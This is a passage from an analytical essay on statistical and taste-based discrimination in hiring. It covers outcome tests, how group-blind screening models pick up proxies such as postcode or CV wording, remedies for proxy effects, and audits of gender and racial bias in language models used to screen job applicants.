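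This test is in one respect easier to apply to AI screeners than to human recruiters. Screeners record a score for every applicant, so an auditor can pick out the workers who scored just above the threshold. It is hard to identify which of a human recruiter's hires were marginal.

Even a comparison of marginal hires depends on the employer's beliefs being accurate. If marginal hires from group B do better, the employer may dislike the group or underestimate its productivity. If marginal hires from both groups do equally well, the employer may still be discriminating statistically. In the earlier example of an equally valid test, an employer who required 70 from group B and 60 from group A would pass this comparison, because both scores correspond to an expected productivity of 60. An employer who exaggerates the difference between the groups but sets a lower standard for group B could also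 pass. Bohren and colleagues conclude that outcome data can sometimes rule out accurate statistical discrimination, but cannot otherwise identify the cause.

They therefore measured beliefs directly. Nearly 600 people in the United States and India answered 50 maths questions. A similar number acted as employers and made wage offers after seeing profiles that gave nationality, gender, age and trivia such as a favourite film. Employers earned a cent for each correct answer from a worker they hired, so offers, scores and beliefs can be compared in the same units.

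| | Gap in wage offers | Gap in actual scores | Gap employers expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian workers' lead over Americans | 2.14 | −0.65 | 2.72 |
| Men's lead over women | 1.05 | 3.32 | 1.89 |

The whole gap in the first row comes from employers' mistaken belief that Indians would do much better than Americans. An outcome test would wrongly attribute it to prejudice against Americans, who received lower offers despite scoring slightly higher. Correcting a false belief can reduce discrimination or increase it. When the researchers told employers the true averages, the Indian workers' advantage fell by half in the next round of offers, but men's advantage over women grew from about 1.1 cents to 1.7 because employers had underestimated the real difference.

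People may also invent beliefs to justify choices they have already made. To check for this, the researchers paid half the employers for accurate answers about group averages, and their answers hardly differed from the other half's. In this artificial setting, the employers worked from written profiles for small sums and never met anyone, so dislike probably had little chance to affect their choices.

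An auditor can find an in-house model's equivalent of a belief about a group by changing the group field and seeing how the prediction changes, then compare the result with how workers from each group perform. A language model can be prompted to predict how each group will perform, but its answer is another output and may not match what drives its scores.

### Does a constant penalty show taste?

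Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *JobFair*, applied the information test to ten language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. They took 300 real CVs from healthcare, finance and construction, removed all signs of gender, and made three versions of each: one labelled male, one labelled female and one unlabelled. The models scored each version from 0 to 10, and the researchers ranked the three versions by score. They repeated this with CVs cut to roughly 10%, 40% and 60% of their passages, chosen at random. They called the bias statistical if the gap between the male and female versions changed with the number of words, and taste-based if it stayed constant.

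Most of the models favoured the female versions, and in eight of the ten the gap did not change significantly with CV length. The researchers concluded that the bias in those eight was taste-based. When CVs were shorter, Claude 3 Sonnet penalised men more, while the smallest model, Llama3-8b-Instruct, treated them better.

The inference from a constant penalty to taste is weak. The researchers ran about 100 statistical tests, so they sensibly guarded against false alarms by counting a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0005. But they inferred taste from the absence of a significant trend, and a strict cutoff makes a real trend easier to miss. The method can detect some trends, since it found that GPT-4o's treatment of applicants who lived far away or had been out of work changed with the length of the CV.

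Cutting passages at random also changes the kind of information in a CV, as well as the amount. One shortened CV may lose its education section while another loses its work history, so the experiment does not meet the condition that Bohren and colleagues set for isolating taste. A belief about something that CVs don't cover would also fail to produce a trend. If a model's scores reflected an association between women and honesty, for example, the gap between men's and women's scores would stay constant because a CV of any length contains almost no evidence of honesty. Yet the gap would come entirely from an inference about the group.

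A constant average can also hide differences underneath. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model with little average discrimination against minorities still gave the same evidence of productivity different weights in different demographic groups. Wang and colleagues, including two of the *JobFair* researchers, later compared 29 models and did find patterns resembling statistical discrimination. They left open whether the beliefs those patterns imply are accurate. The constant gap in *JobFair* is better described as a fixed adjustment for gender, and its cause is unknown.

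### Does the concept excuse racism?

Some economists object to the idea of statistical discrimination itself. William Spriggs, an economist at Howard University and chief economist of the American trade union federation AFL-CIO, published an open letter, *A teachable moment?*, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020. Spriggs (2020) wrote that, for black economists, the concept is "a constant micro-aggression" and "a model that makes no sense".

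Spriggs asked how employers, faced with endlessly varied people, could all settle on race as the useful marker without history, law and social norms. He also found it suspicious that these supposedly rational statisticians discover only negative traits that go with being black. He mocked economists who accept that prejudice segregated housing and schools but assume that employers are objective. He called this the "two-bus theory", because one bus would have to take the prejudiced people away and another would have to bring in new people to decide on jobs and mortgages.

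Spriggs is right about the history. Neither Phelps's formula nor Arrow's model explains why employers sort people by race in the first place. In a reply, *A Teachable Moment?* (2020), Kartik Athreya of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond conceded part of the criticism, writing that economists had been slow to see racial discrimination as a central driver of the disparities they observed.

The objection is weaker against the claim that people infer productivity from group membership. The employers in the wage-offer experiment changed their offers when they learned the true averages, which is hard to explain by dislike alone. But the sociologist Mario Small told Quartz that a manager who changes their mind after learning more about a black applicant may have been sceptical at first because of racism.

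In the same article, the legal scholar Sonja Starr, who has studied employers' assumptions about criminal records, defended the concept of statistical discrimination as useful for understanding how discrimination works. But Starr agreed that people can use it to excuse bigotry, and noted that the employers in that research had exaggerated the difference between black and white applicants. Starr saw "no moral or legal distinction" between making negative assumptions about a group and disliking it, and suggested the term "stereotyping" instead.

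There is some evidence that learning about the theory of statistical discrimination can encourage people to practise it. In an experiment summarised by the Institute for Gender and the Economy, András Tilcsik studied about 2,500 Americans with managerial experience. Some read an explanation of statistical discrimination based on textbooks and articles, while others read about taste-based discrimination or an unrelated subject. All then chose four of ten candidates in a simulated hiring round. Those who had read about statistical discrimination considered stereotypes more accurate and more acceptable, and 45% of their hires were women, compared with about half in the control groups. The effects were smaller among participants who read the same explanation with criticism of it.

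## Whether a model trained for accuracy uses group membership

According to premise 2, a model that maximises accuracy will use group membership if membership carries information. For in-house models and vendor assessments, which learn from recorded outcomes, much of this follows from how training works. I assume for now that the labels measure true performance, which keeps the argument simple. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) argues that accuracy is a poor measure when the labels are biased. I also assume that the records cover everyone, although employers see outcomes only for the people they hired.

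### The best prediction is an average

A common way to train a model is to minimise its average squared error, which is the square of the difference between the prediction and the label, averaged over all the records. The model has to make the same prediction for everyone with identical features. If four workers have identical features but outputs of 40, 50, 60 and 70, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is their mean output, 55. Any other prediction, *c*, raises the average squared error by (*c* − 55)².

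The same holds for every combination of features. The most accurate model possible therefore predicts the average outcome among people with the applicant's features. Statisticians call this the conditional expectation and write it E[*Y* | *X*], where *Y* is the outcome and *X* the features.

If the model also receives group membership, *G*, the best prediction becomes E[*Y* | *X*, *G*]. Where members of groups A and B with the same features have the same average outcome, the two predictions are equal and the model gains nothing from the extra field. Where their averages differ by *d*, separating the groups reduces the average squared error by

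*s* × (1 − *s*) × *d*²

where *s* is group B's share of the people with those features. If the groups are equally large and differ by 10 points, the saving is 25. So, given enough data, training for accuracy makes a model use the group wherever *d* is not zero, whether or not anyone intended it to. Phelps's formula is the special case with one test score and normal distributions, in which *d* equals (1 − *r*) times the difference between the group means.

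Whether a model trained for accuracy uses group membership depends on how much output differs between members of different groups who look alike on everything else. That difference may be quite unlike the overall difference between the groups. If members of group B produce less only because they have less experience, a model that receives everyone's experience will not use group membership. But two groups may produce the same on average even though group B has more schooling. Members of group B then produce less at any given level of schooling, and the most accurate model predicts lower output for them than for others with the same schooling.

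Many screeners predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a manager will rate the worker highly. For these screeners, the best prediction is the proportion of yeses among people with the same features, and the rest of the argument still applies.

### Taking the group away

The obvious precaution is to use a group-blind model, which does not receive group membership as an input. How much this helps depends on the model's other inputs.

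Suppose that groups A and B are equally large and that average output is 60 in group A and 50 in group B, for reasons that nobody has recorded. Apart from group membership, the only information about applicants is whether they live in a particular postcode, where 80% of group B and 20% of group A live. Living there does not affect anyone's output. A model given both group membership and postcode would ignore the postcode and predict 60 for everyone in group A and 50 for everyone in group B.

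The blind model can only compare people by postcode. Four-fifths of the people inside the postcode belong to group B, so their average output is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 60 = 52. Outside it, the proportions are reversed and the average is 58. The blind model therefore predicts output 6 points lower for people who live in the postcode than for those who live outside it.

| Applicant | Share of own group | Prediction with group | Prediction without group | Change |
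|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, outside the postcode | 80% | 60 | 58 | −2 |
| Group A, inside the postcode | 20% | 60 | 52 | −8 |
| Group B, outside the postcode | 20% | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| Group B, inside the postcode | 80% | 50 | 52 | +2 |

The average prediction is now 56.8 for group A and 53.2 for group B. Blinding the model to group membership has cut the gap by almost two-thirds, from 10 points to 3.6. But members of group A who live in the postcode now lose 8 points because of who their neighbours are, while members of group B who live elsewhere gain 8 points.

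Patty and Penn's check for statistical discrimination, which compares the scores an employer requires from each group, gives an ambiguous result here. Under the blind model, neighbours from the two groups face the same requirement, but people in a postcode where four out of five residents belong to group B need 6 more points on whatever else the employer measures. The postcode itself has no effect on output, so the whole 6 points is statistical discrimination, based on inferring group membership from postcode, which is less precise than observing it directly.

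### How much of a feature's weight is proxy

Few real features are as useless in themselves as this postcode. A long commute might make people late, for example, so that the address predicts output partly for its own sake and partly as a proxy. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, separate the two parts with a standard result from econometrics, the formula for omitted-variable bias. In a linear model with one such feature, it amounts to:

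weight in the blind model = the feature's own effect + group effect × difference in group share

The last term is group B's share of the people who have the feature minus its share of the people who don't. For the postcode, the formula gives 0 + (−10) × (0.8 − 0.2) = −6.

Yang and Dobbie illustrate this with 100 hypothetical defendants, half black and half white, whom a court wants to sort by their risk of missing a hearing. Eighty percent of the black defendants and 30 percent of the white defendants have a criminal record. When the model includes race, a record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted risk and being black adds 33.0. When the model leaves race out, a record adds 70.7 points, and almost a quarter of that comes from using the record as a proxy for race. The gap between the average predictions for black and white defendants is 60 points with race in the model and about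 35 without it. It would be 27 points if a record counted only for what it predicts among people of the same race.

An auditor who has group data can run the same comparison on a screener by training it once with the group and once without, and seeing which weights change. Inspecting the list of inputs is much less informative. Yang and Dobbie reviewed the risk tools that American courts and police use and found that all of them omitted race, but that developers had no consistent principle for which correlated inputs to drop. Several tools left out education or employment, yet every one kept the current charge and criminal history. Developers also can't realistically drop every correlated input, because nearly all inputs are correlated with race.

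### Adding more proxies

A model with several proxies can combine them. Suppose the employer also records which of two schools each applicant attended. The schools split the groups 80 to 20, as the postcode does, and school and postcode are unrelated within each group. An applicant with both the school and the postcode more common in group B then has a 94% chance of belonging to that group, and the model docks that person 9.4 of the 10 points. The gap between the group averages rises from 3.6 points to 5.3. It would be 6.6 with three such proxies, 8.1 with five and 9.5 with ten.

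In general, the gap equals the unexplained difference between the groups multiplied by the share of variation in group membership that the other features account for. That share is 36% for postcode alone and 95% for ten independent proxies. Real proxies overlap, so each new one adds less than an independent one would. But a modern screener may have thousands of features, and with enough of them, removing the group field changes almost nothing.

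Adding proxies also changes who in group A loses points. With one proxy, a fifth of group A loses 8 points. With two, only 4% of the group has both markers typical of group B, but those people lose 9.4 points. A blind model with many proxies therefore makes fewer mistakes about who belongs to which group, but it treats the members of group A it mistakes for group B almost exactly as it treats group B.

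Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, expect this problem to grow as AI improves and data accumulates. That follows arithmetically if the unexplained difference between groups stays constant, but the added data may also explain that difference.

### Including the group in order to remove it

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose that developers include group membership when training the model, so that the weight on postcode does not pick up the group's effect. When scoring applicants, the model then uses the same group value for everyone, such as the population average. Each feature's weight reflects how it predicts the outcome within groups, and an applicant's own membership does not affect the score.

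In a modified version of the earlier example, living in the postcode does lower output by 2 points, on top of the unexplained 10-point difference between the groups. The last column of the table shows how much accuracy each method loses, measured as the increase in average squared error over a model that uses both postcode and group membership.

| Method | Penalty for the postcode | Gap between group averages | Added squared error |
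|---|---|---|---|
| Use group and postcode | 2, plus 10 for group B | 11.2 | 0 |
| Use postcode only | 8 | 4.8 | 16 |
| Train with group, then hold it constant | 2 | 1.2 | 25 |
| Use neither | 0 | 0 | 32 |

Pope and Sydnor's method is more accurate than banning the postcode, because it keeps the 2 points that reflect the postcode's own predictive value. It is less accurate than the ordinary blind model, which gets part of its accuracy by using the postcode as a proxy for group membership.

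Pope and Sydnor tested the method on data from Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services, a system that US states use to score people claiming unemployment benefits by how likely they are to exhaust them. States refer those at high risk to services that help them find work. Congress required the system in 1993, according to Coffey Communications' *Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services Evaluation of State Worker Profiling Models* (2007). The inputs typically include education, previous wages, occupation and time in the last job. Civil rights law forbids using age, race or sex, but many permitted inputs correlate with them.

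On these data, Pope and Sydnor found that their method removed the proxy effects while preserving accuracy relative to banning contentious variables outright. As in hiring, the model ranks workers by their predicted outcomes in the labour market. But a claimant with an unfavourable forecast gets help, whereas a job applicant with one does not get an interview. A group whose members stay unemployed for longer could therefore benefit from a proxy here but be harmed by it in a hiring screen.

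Yang and Dobbie tested the same approach on New York City's pretrial system, and also tested an alternative that fits the model to white defendants only and then applies it to everyone. Both methods led to substantially fewer detentions of black defendants than the commonly used kinds of algorithm did. Prince and Schwarcz's suggested legal remedies also include models that isolate the predictive power of permitted variables.

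The method has limits. A developer needs to know the group of everyone in the training data, which many employers don't record. It also works cleanly only if a feature means the same thing in both groups, since otherwise no single within-group weight exists. And it leaves in place any gap that comes through a feature's own effect, such as the 1.2 points in the table. (Developers can also look for an equally accurate model that disadvantages a group less, which is a different remedy.)

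### What anonymised CVs give away

The postcode example assumes that other features reveal the group. The best-known case of this in hiring is a CV-screening tool that Amazon built and later abandoned, and which became a public controversy in 2018. The tool had learned from past hiring, in which most successful applicants were men. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) describes how the model was not given applicants' gender but picked it up from their language, including words such as "executed" and "captured", which men were more likely to use. The case shows that a model can infer sex from a CV, but the tool's labels were hiring decisions, so it reveals little about what a model trained on accurate performance records would do.

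Parasurama and Sedoc used 709,000 CVs from eight American IT firms to measure how much a CV reveals about gender. Men and women often do different jobs, so the researchers paired each man's CV with one from a woman with a similar degree, field, skills and experience. They trained models to tell the men's CVs from the women's and scored each model by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen man and a randomly chosen woman in the right order. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

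A simple model that only counted words scored 0.85. It scored 0.78 after the researchers removed names, email addresses and links, and 0.75 after they also removed hobbies and words such as "waitress". A more sophisticated language model scored 0.82 on the same stripped text, and 0.80 among applicants for the same job. The most predictive remaining words included "scout", "intramural" and "forklift" for men, and "ballet" and "Wellesley", a women's college, for women.

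The postcode in the earlier example would score 0.80 on this measure, so an anonymised CV in this sample indicated an applicant's sex about as well as that postcode indicated the applicant's group. A blind model could therefore retain roughly a third of any unexplained difference between men and women.

AI writing tools may add their own proxies for group membership. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) took 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company and gave each one 40 different names, half male and half female, half German and half Turkish. They had language models write a CV for every combination. They then deleted the names, converted gendered job titles to a neutral form, and trained a simple classifier to guess which sort of name had been on each CV. It scored 0.90 on text by GPT-4o-mini and 0.915 on text by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite,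 about what two independent postcodes would give. The main giveaway was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use "Fachmann" and Gemini tended to use "Profi".

The men and women in this experiment had exactly the same qualifications, so these words were related to nothing about the applicants except, indirectly, their sex, which makes them as pure a proxy as the postcode. The classifier was barely better than chance at distinguishing German names from Turkish ones, scoring between 0.50 and 0.54.

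Ethnicity was much easier to recover in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, by Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026). They wrote CVs without names for jobs in Singapore, and included languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of a particular ethnicity and sex. Language models identified ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 and sex with scores of 0.911 to 0.980. (F1 combines the share of a group's members that a model finds with the share of its guesses that are right, and 1 is perfect.) The models relied almost entirely on languages to identify ethnicity. When the researchers removed them, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 0.972 to 0.130. Tan and colleagues based the markers on common stereotypes, such as mosque volunteering for Malay applicants, so real CVs probably reveal less.

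The weakest result comes from *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026), which used real letters for a medical residency programme. Models predicted the applicant's gender with 63% accuracy after the researchers neutralised names and pronouns, and with 60% accuracy after they also removed the words most predictive of gender.

A model that can infer an applicant's group does not necessarily use it. Leininger and colleagues call this leakage of group information a precondition for bias, and warn against treating it as evidence of discriminatory hiring. The same conclusion follows from the conditional expectation that a model trained for accuracy estimates, because a proxy for the group does not improve accuracy unless the group predicts the outcome.

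Parasurama and Sedoc also trained a screener to predict which applicants the IT firms had called back, then deleted words from the CVs, starting with those that revealed the most about gender. The gender model's score fell to about 0.7 before the screener lost any accuracy, so the most gendered words contributed almost nothing to predicting callbacks. Further deletions made the screener less accurate, but by then they had removed more than 10,000 terms, probably including job-related ones. They didn't retrain the gender model after each deletion. A retrained model might have predicted gender better from the remaining text, so 0.7 may understate how much the CVs still revealed.

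### When individual data leaves the group little to add

Better information about individuals makes group membership less useful for prediction. Cowgill and Tucker (2019) apply this point to machine learning in *Economics, Fairness and Algorithmic Bias*. They expect employers to drop crude demographic proxies as data about individual workers improve.

Phelps's formula shows how fast this could happen. With a 10-point difference between the group means, one test with a reliability of 0.5 leaves a penalty of 5 points. If the errors on different tests are unrelated, averaging four such tests raises the reliability to 0.8 and cuts the penalty to 2 points. Averaging nine tests cuts it to 1 point, and averaging 19 cuts it to half a point. The penalty never reaches zero, but it soon becomes too small to affect many decisions.

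This also limits the effect of proxies. By inferring group membership, a blind model can lower a person's score by at most the group difference that remains after accounting for the individual data. If that difference is 2 points, the penalty cannot exceed 2 points, however many proxies the model has. More data therefore makes group membership easier to infer but less useful for prediction, and if the new data really measure performance, the second effect eventually outweighs the first.

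The remaining difference may also be too small for a model to learn. Every extra feature adds some error, because the model must estimate its weight from limited records. Suppose that a fifth of a firm's workers belong to group B, that the remaining difference is 2 points, and that individual output typically varies by 10 points around the prediction. Using group membership reduces squared error by 0.2 × 0.8 × 2² = 0.64, but estimating its effect adds roughly 100 divided by the number of workers in the data, which is 2 for 50 workers and 0.02 for 5,000. With fewer than about 160 workers, the model would be more accurate without group membership. Premise 2 is therefore most likely to hold for large employers and for vendors that pool many clients' records.

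Researchers have found some models trained without group membership that barely reconstruct it. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes a model trained, without gender, on Japanese credit decisions in which gender was an important factor. The association between the model's decisions and gender was only 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) reports a similar result for a predictive policing model that scores people from eight facts, such as age and previous arrests for violent offences. No part of that model with more than a slight association with race or gender had much influence on the score. Neither model screens job applicants, and eight inputs are too few to count as rich data. The results show that models don't always reconstruct group membership, but they don't show that data about individuals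 prevented it in these cases.

Group membership can also remain predictive even when a model has a lot of data on each applicant. The calculation with 19 tests holds only if the tests' errors are unrelated. If half the noise in every test comes from a common source, such as unfamiliarity with timed tests, their combined reliability cannot rise above two-thirds however many tests the applicant takes, so the penalty never falls below 3.3 points.

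A model may have the equivalent of four test scores for an applicant with ten years' experience but only one for a school leaver or a recent immigrant. The most accurate model that is given group membership lowers its prediction for a member of group B by 2 points when it has four scores and by 5 when it has one. People at the start of their careers therefore face more statistical discrimination than the average across all applicants would suggest.

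Cowgill and Tucker point out that customers' prejudices can also affect the label. If the label is sales revenue, those prejudices would make group membership useful for prediction even if the model had perfect information about each applicant's skill.

A feature can also predict productivity less accurately for one group, and then group membership adds information even if both groups have the same average productivity. In the earlier example, the test had a reliability of 0.8 for one group and 0.5 for the other, so a score of 70 meant an expected productivity of 66 in the first group and 60 in the second.

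A model that can't see group membership must give the test the same weight for everyone, and Cowgill and Tucker note that a model which minimises total error will fit the majority better. If the minority, whose productivity the test measures more noisily, makes up a tenth of applicants, the best straight line gives the test a weight of about 0.75. It predicts 65 for applicants who score 70 and 35 for those who score 30. For the majority, both predictions are about 1 point off. For the minority, the prediction is 5 points above expected productivity for high scorers and 5 points below it for low scorers. Withholding group membership from this model therefore harms the minority's low scorers, whom the test already served worst.

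## What language models do when they screen applicants

Premise 2 doesn't carry over directly to a prompted language model, because nobody trained it on recorded hiring or job outcomes.

A base model's best prediction is still an average, but of what people write, which may differ a good deal from how workers perform. If most texts about nurses refer to women, a base model predicts text better by learning that association, whether or not women make better nurses. It learns a false stereotype just as readily if enough writers repeat it.

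Post-training adds norms against prejudice, which may weaken an association that the base model learned, or overshoot and create the opposite one. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues compare a language model to a human evaluator who rates candidates from an intuitive sense of what makes a good employee, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how group membership affects such a model's ratings.

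### Before and after post-training

Wang and colleagues' comparison of 29 models is the most informative experiment because it tested models from both stages of training. The researchers generated 100 candidate profiles for each of 177 occupations, using US data on the education, experience and skills that each job requires. They turned each profile into eight versions of a CV, each stating a different combination of sex, race (Black or white) and disability status. Each model then had to choose between two candidates, 400 times per occupation. The two always came from different profiles, so the researchers could estimate how much weight a model gave to each qualification and stated trait.

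The table shows how much more or less often a candidate succeeded than an otherwise identical candidate from the comparison group.

| Candidate | 9 base models | 20 post-trained models | Human employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | +3% | +13% | +4% |
| Black, compared with white | +2% | +8% | −32% |
| Disabled, compared with non-disabled | −3% | −6% | −41% |

An advantage of 13% means that the model picks the woman over an equally qualified man about 53% of the time. For the post-trained models, this advantage has about the same effect as an extra year of education.

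The human figures come from a meta-analysis of 169 correspondence experiments between 2005 and 2020. They measure how often employers responded positively to an application, whereas the models had to choose between two applications, so the columns are only roughly comparable. A large experiment with Fortune 500 firms, which Wang and colleagues cite as a check, found a penalty of only about 9% for Black applicants. The models reverse the direction of racial discrimination relative to both benchmarks, but they differ much more from the meta-analysis average than from the Fortune 500 result.

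To isolate the effect of post-training, the researchers compared ten post-trained models with their own base versions. Post-training increased the advantage of women by 396% and that of Black candidates by 413%, and deepened the disability penalty by 152%. (These percentages refer to log odds, the scale on which the researchers measured every effect.)

Much of this increase reflects a general change in how strongly the models' preferences affect their choices. Base models choose almost at random, and post-training also increased the weight on each qualification by between 235% and 352%. Relative to education, the effects of sex and race hardly changed. In the matched pairs, being a woman was worth 1.2 years of education before post-training and 1.3 years after it, and being Black was worth 0.9 years before and 1.0 after. The disability penalty shrank from 1.6 years to 0.9.

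Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the disability penalty in the training data of Olmo 3, the only family they tested whose post-training data are fully public. Among about 110,000 safety-related examples, 4.6% mentioned disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. Examples containing arguments for a group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. This fits the idea that models learn to favour the groups most often defended in their training data, but they didn't retrain a model on more balanced data to see whether the penalty disappeared.

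### Credentials and missing information

Wang and colleagues identified two patterns behind the group effects. First, post-trained models give more weight to the same qualifications when the candidate belongs to a disadvantaged group. Raising general skills by one standard deviation increased the odds of selection by 21% for a white man without a disability, but by 38% for an otherwise identical woman. The figures for Black and disabled men were similar to hers. Women and Black candidates also gained more from each year of work experience, while disabled candidates gained slightly less.

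Human evaluators sometimes do this too, for instance because they infer that someone who faced more obstacles in earning the same credentials must be more able. That inference would be statistical discrimination in the group's favour.

The second pattern appears when information is missing. The CVs described general skills in the work section. Candidates with no work experience had no such section, so the model had no information about their general skills either. The next table repeats the comparison separately for candidates with and without experience.

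| Candidate | With work experience | Without work experience |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | +15% | +10% |
| Black, compared with white | +10% | +8% |
| Disabled, compared with non-disabled | −7% | −11% |

All three groups did relatively worse without the work section. The change for Black candidates was not statistically significant across all 20 post-trained models, but in the matched pairs, post-training introduced a significant penalty for each group.

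This resembles statistical discrimination because Phelps's formula gives the group average more weight when there is less information about the individual. If a model assigns women a lower average skill, hiding their skills should hurt them. But an employer who applied the formula with that lower average would also rate women below equally qualified men, whereas these models favored women even when the skills were hidden. The results look more like a bonus for women combined with a somewhat lower estimate of their average skill.

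The evidence for that lower expectation has weaknesses. A missing work section shows that the candidate has never held a job, so the models may simply judge inexperience more harshly in some groups. The two patterns may also overlap, because the researchers estimated them in separate regressions. If women gain more from each year of experience, having none hurts them more, even if the models infer nothing about hidden skills.

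The second pattern is also smaller. Wang and colleagues calculate that post-training raised the log odds of a woman with average qualifications by 0.140 through the first pattern and lowered them by 0.014 through the second. For disabled candidates, the figures are 0.037 and 0.015. Together, the two effects would leave disabled candidates slightly better off, but post-training increased their overall penalty by 0.053. Most of that penalty therefore seems to be a fixed deduction that neither pattern explains.

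Wang and colleagues could not check whether the beliefs implied by these patterns are accurate, because their candidates are fictitious and never do any work. They also drew qualifications without regard to group, so any belief a model applied came from its training, not from the applicants it screened.

Hoffmann and colleagues found a similar but less consistent pattern in Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored freelance software developers. Having no completed projects or badge on the platform lowered everyone's score, but the penalty was about 6% larger for men with Arabic names than for men with European ones. The penalty for lacking experience was about 3% smaller for men with Arabic names, and a single low estimate of the group would not produce both results.

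### What other audits found

In the best-known early audit, from 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested three models on about 550 real CVs. HR Dive reported that the models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time, and never favoured a Black man's name over a white man's.

The university's announcement, *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024), called the models in the study "state-of-the-art large language models". *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) describes them more precisely as embedding models. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, and software then ranks CVs by how close their numbers are to those of the job description. Nobody asks the model whom to hire, so training it to answer that question fairly may have little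 effect on the ranking. The study is therefore a poor guide to prompted chat models, though employers may still use embeddings to search CVs.

Audits that ask a model for a hiring judgement mostly find an advantage for women. Gaebler and colleagues took the CVs and interview transcripts of 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas and changed names, pronouns and other details to signal sex and race. Eight models from 2023 and early 2024 generally rated the female versions moderately higher. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious CVs from 0 to 100, and women scored 0.45 points higher on average. They later extended the test to five models, all of which favoured women (VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, 2025).

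In the largest comparison of models, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) took about 6,000 real job postings and asked 14 models whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. The candidates came in pairs that were identical except for the name. Of the 12 models released since 2024 that they tested for gender bias, ten significantly favoured women. Most of the gaps were under one percentage point, but Claude 3 Haiku's was 5.8 points. Because it invited only a quarter of candidates, men were roughly four-fifths as likely as women to be invited.

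Results for race vary more. Gaebler and colleagues found that most models rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants somewhat above white ones. In An and colleagues' experiment, Black women scored 0.38 points above white men, but Black men scored 0.30 points below them. Differences this small can still affect who passes a cutoff. With a pass mark of 80, which about 35% of candidates reached, Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than white men, and Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely. Gao and colleagues found that nine of the 13 models released since 2024 favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no significant difference.

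Some reported disparities are just noise. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave the same profile six names, one each for white, Black and Hispanic men and women. In an early draft, they compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the gap between two repeat runs. The first gap was 2.4 times the second, and they interpreted this as substantial disparity. But the gap between the highest and lowest of six random numbers is, on average, about 2.25 times the gap between two, so nearly all of the apparent disparity came from comparing six scores with two.

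After correcting this, they tested 34 combinations of model, task and prompt. Four, all in hiring, showed a consistent ordering of the groups, and in each of them white men's names scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In one of the four, Claude Sonnet advanced 50% of the white men and 65% of the Black women. US guidance treats a ratio below four-fifths, as this one is, as a warning sign of adverse impact. But the difference is about seven decisions out of 48, and with only five names per group it could reflect the particular names.

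In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had the newest models in these audits, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, rate 572 CVs against seven job criteria. They found no significant effect of gender, ethnicity or origin on scores or ranks. But the models rated the same CVs differently from run to run. On an average run, 30% of Luna's usual top five candidates and 18% of Sol's dropped out of the top five. That much variation could hide a small bias, and it means some applicants miss the shortlist by chance.

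### Why the audits disagree

Gao and colleagues attribute the differences to the generation of the model. In their data, OpenAI's models favoured white names in 2023, slightly favoured Black names in 2024 and showed no gap in 2026. They suggest that post-training first overcorrected the base model's bias and then became more precise.

The recent part of this account fits the results for GPT-6. The reversal after 2023 is less certain because the only evidence for it comes from GPT-3.5, and other researchers got different results from that model. The table compares how two models treated women and Black candidates in different tasks.

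| Model | Task | Women, compared with men | Black, compared with white |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Invite, yes or no (Gao and colleagues) | Worse | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Score from 0 to 100 (An and colleagues) | Better | Women better, men worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Rate real teachers from 1 to 5 (Gaebler and colleagues) | Better | Better |
| GPT-4o-mini | Invite, yes or no (Gao and colleagues) | Better | Better |
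| GPT-4o-mini | Estimate a salary (Keita and colleagues) | Worse | Less consistent |

The researchers may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but the table suggests that the task matters at least as much as the model's age.

Keita and colleagues made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs and had five older models estimate what each person would earn. The estimates were 1% to 3% higher for men with every model and both recruiter roles. Part of the gap came from wording, since the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic". But in several cases a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate even when the wording was the same. Models may favour men here because a salary estimate is a prediction about the labour market, where men do earn more on average, whereas a hiring recommendation is a judgement to which norms of fairness apply.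 If so, a model could discriminate statistically when asked for a forecast and favour women when asked for a decision. None of these studies tested that explanation directly.

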